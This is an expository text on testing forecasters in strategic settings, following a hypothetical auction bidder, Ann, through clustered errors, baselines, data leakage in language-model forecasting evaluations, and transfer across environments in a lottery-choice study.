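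The third method, searching for failures, can make a model look much less accurate than random sampling does. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) uses 486 matrix games with three actions per player. Of these, 86 came from laboratory experiments, 200 had random payoffs, and an algorithm designed the other 200 so that the level-1 model would predict them badly. The level-1 model correctly predicted the most common choice in 72% of the laboratory games, 87% of the random ones and 36% of the designed ones, compared with 33% for random guessing.

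The designed games show that the level-1 model has a serious weakness, but not how often people meet such games. Its accuracy on the whole collection is about 64%, a figure that depends on how many games of each type the researchers included. The designed games are also a poor basis for ranking the level-1 model against others, because the algorithm chose them to make that model predict badly.

Some games will look like failures by chance, so any failures a search finds have to be checked with new data. The researchers selected the designed games by predicting how people would play, and only then recruited people to play them. Ann could search for invented bidding strategies that defeat her program, then run new auctions against them. If she finds none, how much that should reassure her depends on how thorough the search was.

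### Count environments, not games

Suppose Ann tests the program on 16 auctions at each of the three held-out houses, or 48 in total. The errors at any one house are likely to be similar because the same people keep bidding there. If they all bid high, the forecasts will repeatedly be too low. The *within-group correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 when errors at the same house are no more alike than errors at different houses, and 1 when all the errors at a house are identical.

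The *design effect* shows how much information this similarity costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of auctions per house. Dividing the total number of auctions by the design effect gives the *effective sample*, the number of independent auctions that would estimate the average error equally well. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5, or 8.5, and the effective sample is 48/8.5, or about 6. Ann's margin of error is then almost three times as wide as it would be with 48 independent auctions. The 2007 Prediction Challenge had the same layout, with 48 games against three groups of opponents.

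The next table compares other ways to arrange the test, still with a correlation of 0.5.

| Houses | Auctions per house | Total auctions | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 160 | 480 | 80.5 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 48 | 2.5 | 19.2 |
| 48 | 1 | 48 | 1.0 | 48.0 |

Spreading the original 48 auctions over twelve houses would more than triple the effective sample, while adding auctions at the same three houses could never raise it above 6.

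The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. If it were 0.1, the original test would have an effective sample size of 19. Three houses are too few to estimate the correlation reliably, so Ann should plan for a range of values.

Tests of language models have the same problem when they include several questions about one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which widen the margin of error when scores within a group are similar. If the scores in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this adjustment is unreliable for small test sets, and proposes a Bayesian model that accounts for the grouping directly. No statistical method can make up for having too few groups.

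Ann could also group the auctions by city or by type of camera. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the right grouping depends on how researchers sampled the data or designed the experiment. Ann sampled houses, so she should group by house. If she only wanted to know about these three houses, she could treat the 48 auctions as separate observations, as long as one auction doesn't affect the next.

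### Freeze the forecaster and fix what it may learn

Before the first test auction, Ann should save a dated copy of the program, its settings and the scoring rule. If the forecasts don't depend on anything that happens during the test, she can store them in advance too, as in *GENSTRAT*.

If she uses the results to improve the program and then tests it again at the same houses, those houses have become part of its development. If she tries 20 equally good versions whose scores differ only by independent chance errors, the best score will, on average, overstate that version's accuracy by almost two standard errors. She would need new houses to measure the chosen version's true error.

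The program can still learn after Ann freezes it. She may want it to update after each auction, since it could do this in real use. She then has to decide in advance what information it will receive and how it will update, and report the error separately for the first, fifth and fifteenth auctions at a new house.

These choices can change the result considerably. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on forecasting news events between January and March 2026, with the news arriving one day at a time. The most accurate model, GPT 5.5, answered 24.8% of the questions correctly when it could search each day's new articles, and 17.9% when no new articles arrived. It answered 31.2% correctly when given each question separately, one day before the answer became known. Each of these scores could be a fair measure of the model, but for a different use.

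### Choose the comparisons

If the program's forecasts are wrong by $60 on average, Ann can't tell from that figure alone whether it is any good. She needs at least four other forecasts of the same bids:

- A naive rule that repeats the highest rival bid from the previous auction at the same house. If the program can't beat this rule, it isn't worth using there.
- A historical average of the highest rival bids at the 17 training houses. This shows whether the program has learned anything more useful than a typical price.
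- An equilibrium forecast based on the number of bidders and the likely range of their values. Habits peculiar to the old houses can't mislead it.
- The same program trained on the test house, which Ann needs to calculate the transfer penalty.

The naive rule uses the latest result from the test house, so the comparison is fair only if the program has that result too. The last comparison needs extra auctions from each test house, because Ann can't use the same auctions to train the local copy and to test it. If she has only a few, the local copy may do worse than the original simply because it had too little data, which would make the transfer penalty negative.

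Ann should also measure how much money each forecast would have made her, as EVPP did for trips in the travel tournament. This is simple in a sealed-bid auction, because she can work out what any bid would have earned from the highest rival bid. Suppose a camera is worth $700 to her, the highest rival bid is $400, and she always bids $10 more than the forecast. A forecast of $380 would lead her to bid $390 and lose. A forecast of $500 has five times the error, but it would lead her to bid $510, win and make $190.

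Ann can keep the comparison fair either by using one bidding rule for every forecast or by using only the training houses to choose the best rule for each forecast.

A measure that reflects the consequences of errors can also rise by a different amount than the average error when a model is tested on unfamiliar situations. In the traffic benchmark based on safety scores, the average distance error was 11% higher on the test scenes than on the familiar ones, while the share of scenes in which a predicted path came too close to another vehicle was 26% higher.

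### Keep the answers out of the forecaster

The way a researcher selects test cases can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a 2025 test includes the question as already settled, the answer must be no. The paper found such flaws in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another. It recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

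Ann would have a similar problem if she built her test from sales records. Auctions in which nobody met the reserve price would be missing, so every price in the test would be at or above the reserve. She should start from the list of scheduled auctions and include the ones without a sale.

Language models are harder to test because their training data may include the results of the test auctions. Developers usually publish a *cutoff date* for a model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the data may include later events. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month, though it could have guessed the date from earlier reports. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the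 model's release. For Ann, the safest choice is to use auctions that haven't happened yet.

A common check for leakage is to compare a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five models only on questions whose answers became known after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier questions, a pattern usually taken as a sign of leakage. This is probably because a model knows more about the period just after its cutoff than about later ones.

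Zhang and Stadie prove that test scores alone can't separate leakage from this effect, but propose two methods that use extra information. A researcher who knows the model's cutoff can compare its error on questions from just before and just after that date. Ordinary knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden increase in error at the cutoff suggests leakage. The researcher could instead use a second model with a cutoff early enough that none of the answers can have been in its training data. Its results give an estimate of how much accuracy changes for legitimate reasons.

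Even partial leakage can distort a test. Suppose a model would give an event a 60% chance without leaked information, but the leak moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of its squared error, so moving it halfway removes three quarters of the error.

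Disguising a well-known game doesn't reliably prevent a model from using what it has memorised. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, rewrote tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The two games are equivalent because the numbers can be arranged in a square whose rows, columns and diagonals add up to 15. Six language models named tic-tac-toe in 59% to nearly 100% of their reasoning summaries. Adding 5 to every number reduced this to between 26% and 63%.

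A model may also recognise a game without naming it, so these figures are minimums. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries for the harder disguise, yet 99% of its moves were optimal. Rada and Lisý conclude that disguises can't cleanly separate memory from reasoning.

If Ann's program uses a language model, she should therefore change the game so that its correct answer differs, as well as changing the names. For example, the seller could refund half the winning bid, which doubles the equilibrium bid in a two-bidder auction. A model that had only memorised to bid half its value would then be wrong.

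### Replay past games in time order

Waiting for new auctions can take months, so Ann may want to test the program on past ones first. She can replay the records in order and give the program only what was available on each date. In *FutureSim*, the models had no access to the live web. They searched a stored collection of 7.36 million articles and could see only those dated up to the current simulated day.

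Goel and colleagues stored their own articles because they found that a commercial search engine's date filter let later information through. In a run where the simulated date was 30 January, the search engine returned a page dated 9 January that listed the medal winners of an Olympic ski race in February. Someone had updated the page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues point out that search engines also leak information more subtly, by ranking old pages according to what has since become important. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 gave prominence to American politics, although that date became politically important only in 2021. To reduce this risk, *FutureSim* uses a search model that finished training in mid-2025, before the events in the test.

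Ann's replay should also reproduce delays and errors in the records. If a house publishes its prices a week late, the program should receive them a week late. If the house later corrected a price, the program should receive the original figure first, though it may be hard to find. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures.

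A replay can't show how rivals would react to the program, because it uses bids they have already made. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their method only suits settings where the forecaster's actions can't significantly change events. If the program helps Ann win more often, the losing dealers may start to bid higher. Her calculated profit could then be right for one sealed-bid auction but too high for a whole season.

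To measure the reaction, Ann would have to use the program at some auction houses, chosen at random, and bid as before at the others. She could then compare how her rivals' bids changed in the two groups over several months. By the reasoning of Abadie and colleagues, she would again count houses rather than auctions, because she would be assigning the program to whole houses. Even with hundreds of auctions at six houses, she would have only three houses with the program and three without.

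## How should the result of such a test be read?

Suppose Ann's program misses the highest rival bid by $45 on average in new auctions at its training houses and by $60 at the three held-out houses. The extra $15 could mean that the program copes badly with unfamiliar bidders, or that bids at the held-out houses are hard for anyone to predict. The copy trained on auctions from those three houses can help her tell which. If that copy misses by $56 there, $11 of the gap comes from those houses being harder to predict, and the transfer penalty is only $4.

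### Separating a hard environment from poor transfer

The same split works for the four-group supply-chain experiment. The forecaster that Pardoe and Stone trained on Group 1 had an error of 0.0606 on new games from that group and 0.0740 on Group 2. A forecaster trained on Group 2 itself had an error of 0.0711 there. The increase is therefore

0.0740 − 0.0606 = (0.0711 − 0.0606) + (0.0740 − 0.0711) = 0.0105 + 0.0029.

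The extra difficulty of Group 2 accounts for 0.0105 of the increase and the transfer penalty for 0.0029, so more than three quarters of the increase was unrelated to unfamiliar opponents.

A forecaster can transfer poorly and still have a low error if the new environment is easy to predict. The forecaster trained on Group 2 had a lower error on Group 3 (0.0676) than on new games from its own group. But the forecaster trained on Group 3 had an error of 0.0615 on that group, so the penalty for training on Group 2 instead was 0.0061, the largest between any two groups in the experiment.

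Whether a penalty is large depends on how much the forecaster improves on a simple rule when it is trained on the group being tested. On Group 2, the forecaster trained on the other three groups had an error of 0.0743, a penalty of 0.0032 compared with training on Group 2 itself. The simple trend rule had an error of 0.1220. Training on Group 2 reduced that error by 0.0509 and training on the other groups reduced it by 0.0477, so about 94% of the improvement remained when the opponents changed. This calculation uses the completeness formula that Zhu and colleagues applied to matrix games, with the trend rule as the worst case and the forecaster trained on Group 2 as the best.

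One forecaster was trained on 150 games from the other groups, and the second on 40 games from Group 2. When the first was trained on only 40 games from a single other group, 89% to 94% of the gain remained, so the extra games explain little of the result.

The percentage also depends on the choice of simple rule, and the trend rule was weak. If a better rule had scored 0.0800, the same forecaster would have kept only 64% of the gain over it. Ann should therefore report the penalty and all the errors behind it, as well as the percentage.

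### A study of 44 groups of people

Four groups of agents can't show how a method usually transfers. Andrews and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their paper, developed a way to estimate this from many domains and tried it on people's choices about lotteries. They define transfer error broadly, as any quantity that depends on the training data and the data from the new domain. They calculate three versions:

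- *Raw transfer error* is the method's error in the new domain.
- *Transfer deterioration* is the raw error divided by the error of the same method when fitted to the new domain. It is the transfer penalty expressed as a ratio, so 1 means no loss.
- *Transfer shortfall* is the raw error divided by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to the new domain.

The last two versions measure the fitted method's error on the data used to fit it. A flexible method can fit some of the noise in those data, which makes its deterioration look worse. Raw error avoids this but doesn't separate poor transfer from the difficulty of the prediction task.

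The data came from 44 groups of people in 14 published papers, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group. Each answer is a *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment that a person considers as good as a lottery with two possible prizes. For example, someone might value a 50% chance of $10 at $3.

Andrews and colleagues compared two economic models with two general-purpose machine-learning methods, which they call black boxes. The first economic model, expected utility, has one parameter for risk aversion. The second, *cumulative prospect theory*, also lets people misjudge probabilities. It values a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise at

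w(p)v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))v(z₂), where w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The function v gives the value of a prize, which is z^α for gains. Losses have their own exponent, so the model has four parameters. With δ at 1 and γ at 0.5, people treat a 10% chance as if it were 25%. If α is also 1, they value a 10% chance of $100 at $25 instead of $10.

One of the black boxes was a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort lotteries into groups and predicts the average answer in each group. The other, kernel regression, gives more weight to lotteries similar to the new one.

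When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the methods on different answers from the same group of people, each black box beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though the margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another, for all 44 × 43 = 1,892 ordered pairs. The *forecast interval* runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resulting errors. The next table gives the intervals, with raw errors in dollars.

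| Method | Raw transfer error | Transfer shortfall | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The methods barely differ at the lower end, but at the upper end the black boxes' raw errors are about twice as large. The random forest beat prospect theory in roughly 35% of the pairs, but rarely by much, and in the worst pair its error was 32.8 times prospect theory's.

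### What the interval guarantees

The interval covers 90% of the errors among the 44 known groups, but the guarantee for a new group is only 86%. The guarantee assumes that the groups are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Adding a 45th group makes 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs of training and test groups, and under exchangeability the next pair is equally likely to be any of them. Of these pairs, 43/45 involve only the known groups, and the interval covers the errors for 90% of those, which gives 0.90 × 43/45 = 0.86.

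In general, with n domains, r of them used for training, and an interval that runs from the 1 − τ quantile to the τ quantile,

guarantee = (2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1).

This holds regardless of how the domains differ or how good the forecaster is, and it does not require the errors to follow a bell curve. The tradeoff is that the interval can be very wide, because it describes the error in a single new domain, and that error will vary however many domains the researcher has collected. Collecting more domains only locates the ends of the interval more precisely.

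### Why the black boxes transferred worse

Overfitting to the habits of one group of people does not seem to explain why the black boxes did worse elsewhere. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with data from a study that presented nearly the same 28 lotteries to people in 30 countries. When they trained on one country and tested on another, the raw errors of all the methods were indistinguishable. If the black boxes had been learning local habits, they should have done worse here too.

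The researchers then divided data from the same study by lottery instead of by country, so that each method trained on one lottery and predicted another. This time the economic models did much better than the black boxes, by an even larger margin than in the main comparison, so the black boxes' poor predictions came from the change of lottery rather than the change of people.

An example adapted from the paper shows why. Suppose an expected-utility model and a decision tree are trained only on the fact that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. The expected-utility model fits this with α at about 0.58, and the tree fits it by always predicting $3. Both miss by $1 if a new group values the same lottery at $4. But suppose a new lottery pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The expected-utility model predicts about $10.90, while the tree still predicts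 $3.

The random forest did worst when its training data covered very few prizes. In three of the 44 groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. For the 129 pairs that used one of these groups for training, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's. For the other pairs, it averaged about 1.4 times prospect theory's.

### How far the finding extends

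The study can't show which kind of method works better when players respond to each other, because what a person would accept in place of a lottery doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The Swedish and airline mergers are more relevant to that question, but there are far too few of them to calculate an interval of this kind.

The 44 groups are also less varied than they appear, because one paper supplied 30 of them. Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis, treating each of the 14 papers as a single domain. The black boxes again transferred worse, but with so few domains the guarantee fell to 78%.

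Training on a single group puts the black boxes at a disadvantage. When the researchers trained on three groups at a time and used them to tune the black boxes, the gap narrowed and the random forest's interval became much shorter. They did not test methods that combine theory with machine learning. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes one, which trains a neural network on data simulated from an economic model and then fine-tunes it on real data. This method did substantially better in option pricing than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data.

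Other research is consistent with the lottery study. Andrews and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Gechter and others that economic models produced better recommendations than black-box models for cash-transfer programmes in new settings. TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* reports that neural networks that were accurate on a large 2021 dataset of risky choices failed to predict behaviour in smaller psychological experiments.

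Two of the study's authors are cautious about its result. Liang writes that researchers need more evidence to establish how broadly it applies. Wu (2026) calls the evidence suggestive in *Computational Methods in Economics*, a dissertation that includes the study.

### How many environments does a safe bound need?

The argument is simpler for Ann's frozen program, because its training data no longer vary. Suppose its average errors at the three test houses were $48, $57 and $75. If the next house is exchangeable with these, each of the four is equally likely to have the largest error. The chance that the new house's error is above $75 is therefore one in four.

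With m test houses, the chance that the next house's error exceeds the worst so far is 1/(m + 1), assuming no ties. The worst error is therefore an upper bound that holds 95% of the time with 19 houses and 99% of the time with 99. With three houses, it holds only 75% of the time. More auctions at those three would make the estimate of each house's error more precise, but would not raise the 75%.

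That figure is an average over all the sets of houses Ann might have drawn. If she happened to draw three easy ones, the chance of a worse error next time is higher than one in four, and she can't tell from the three errors whether the houses were easy. The rule also doesn't limit how far the next error could exceed $75.

Ann has only 20 houses, and she needs most of them for training. She could instead use the method of Andrews and colleagues, training on one house and testing on another for all 380 ordered pairs. The largest of those errors would be an upper bound with a guarantee of 19/21, about 90%. But the bound would apply to a program trained on one house, which is probably less accurate than the one she plans to use.

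### When the next environment is not exchangeable

Exchangeability fails if Ann knows in advance that the next house differs from the others, for example that it has twice as many bidders as any she has tested. It also fails if bidding is becoming more competitive every year, because the newest house is then likely to be the hardest. The choice of test sites can cause the same problem. Allcott's research on energy-saving trials, which Andrews and colleagues cite, found that characteristics of the chosen sites were related to the size of the effect.

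If Ann knows how the houses she will visit differ from those she tested, she can reweight the results. Suppose half the test houses were busy but 80% of her future ones will be. She would give each busy house a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each quiet one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

More often, she could only guess at a limit to the difference. Andrews and colleagues express this limit as a number Γ. If Γ is 2, any kind of environment is at most twice as common, and at least half as common, among future environments as among those tested. The guarantee for an upper bound becomes

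τ(n − r)/(n + Γ²).

The upper bound's guaranteed coverage falls as Γ, the allowed difference between the new domain and the sampled ones, increases. With 44 domains, one training domain and τ at 0.95, coverage is at least 91% when Γ is 1 (exact exchangeability), 85% when Γ is 2 and 59% when Γ is 5. The bound also has to rise to the highest value that such a difference could produce. At every quantile from the median up, prospect theory's worst-case upper bound was no higher than the random forest's for any value of Γ, so that comparison doesn't depend on exact exchangeability.

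Reweighting can't help with an environment that has no counterpart in the test. If all 20 houses use first-price rules, no set of weights can turn their results into an estimate for second-price rules.

### Players who adapt

The order of environments matters when players respond to the forecaster. Suppose Ann tests her program on the past records of 19 houses, where the rival bidders had never faced it. She then starts using it, and the dealers who lose to her change how they bid. The 20th house now differs from the first 19 because it came later. If the dealers attend many houses and learn a little more at each one, every new error could be larger than all the earlier ones. The chance that the next error exceeds the worst past one would then be close to 100% rather than 5%, and she couldn't detect this from the 19 recorded errors.

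Bidders can adapt within a house without breaking exchangeability. Ann could use the program for a whole season at each of 19 houses and record the error at the end, after the bidders had responded. A season at a 20th house would be comparable as long as its bidders had learned nothing from the other houses.

Andrews and colleagues describe a similar extension for policy changes, which uses two samples from each domain, one from before the change and one from after. They say the main difficulty is collecting enough of these pairs. For Ann, 19 seasons of real bidding would be far more expensive than 19 sets of old records, and dealers who travel between houses could still spoil the comparison.

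### What a good result leaves open

A forecaster that passes a test on one kind of change may fail on another. The study of 30 countries used the same methods and source of data throughout, but a researcher who had varied only the people would have concluded that the black boxes transferred as well as the economic models, and would have missed the large difference that appeared when only the lotteries varied. In Ann's case, success with unfamiliar bidders would be evidence about other unfamiliar bidders at similar houses, but not about a new auction rule.

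Low errors in most environments don't rule out a very large error in another. In the lottery study, 95% of prospect theory's raw errors were below about $16, but the largest was nearly $28,000. Most of that error reflects the difficulty of the domain, which probably had very large prizes. Prospect theory's error was never more than about six times the lowest that any of the methods could achieve, so none of them could have had an error below roughly $4,600 there, even when fitted to the answers themselves. Someone who had staked money on the forecast would still have lost it, whatever the cause of the error.

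Accuracy should also be judged separately from profit, because Deep Maize earned slightly more with the less accurate of two forecasters. A good tournament result doesn't prove that a program's forecasts were good, since other parts of the program may explain the result. In the 2006 final, TacTex-06 sold every type of computer at a higher average price than any rival during the first third of each game. Either good forecasts or a good sales strategy could explain those prices.

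Pardoe and Stone ran games between copies of TacTex that differed only in their forecasters, so the results isolate the forecaster's effect. The copy that used the trend rule made less money, and about two thirds of the shortfall was lost revenue. Ann could similarly swap forecasters in her own bidding program. She could also record how much money she lost at each house through forecasting errors and apply the 1/(m + 1) rule to those losses, since the rule works for any measure of performance.

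### What a bad result leaves open

A method that fails one test can still be useful. The failure may have a cause outside the method, such as the bug that Wellman and colleagues suspected in the newer version of ATTac. It may also come from a gap in the training data that the designer can fill. In the lottery study, the random forest's worst results came largely from training groups with a single pair of prizes, so a user could avoid many of these results by checking the range of prizes first.

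A failure can even lead to a better model. The level-1 model of matrix games did badly in games designed to make it fail. In separate work, Fudenberg and Liang examined games where machine learning succeeded and the economic models failed, and noticed that people were choosing as if they disliked risk. As Liang recounts, they added risk aversion to the level-1 model. The new version matched the black-box models on the existing data and continued to do well in new games, including in a later study by other researchers.

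### Does a successful equilibrium forecast mean that players are in equilibrium?

A forecaster that assumes equilibrium can be right even when the players aren't in equilibrium, because other kinds of behaviour can produce the same outcome. If Ann and Ben bid half their values only because a friend told them to, the equilibrium forecast of their average price is still exactly right.

A good fit is stronger evidence about the players if the model could easily have failed. Liang describes a measure called *restrictiveness*, which researchers calculate by fitting a model to randomly generated behaviour. A score of 0 means the model can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits random behaviour no better than a simple baseline. Prospect theory scores only 0.28 for lotteries with two prizes, so its good fit there may reflect flexibility more than a correct account of how people choose. An equilibrium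 forecast with no adjustable parameters can't be adjusted to fit the data, so it is less likely to fit well by luck.

Even so, a single success can't distinguish equilibrium play from a rule of thumb that predicts the same behavior. We can tell them apart by testing a change for which their predictions differ. For example, if a third bidder joined the auction, Ann and Ben would raise their bids to two thirds of their values in equilibrium, but would still bid half if they were following their friend's advice.

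The students in Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's experiment bid close to the equilibrium level with five bidders, but not with three or fourteen. A researcher who had run only the five-bidder auctions could easily have concluded that the students were playing the equilibrium.
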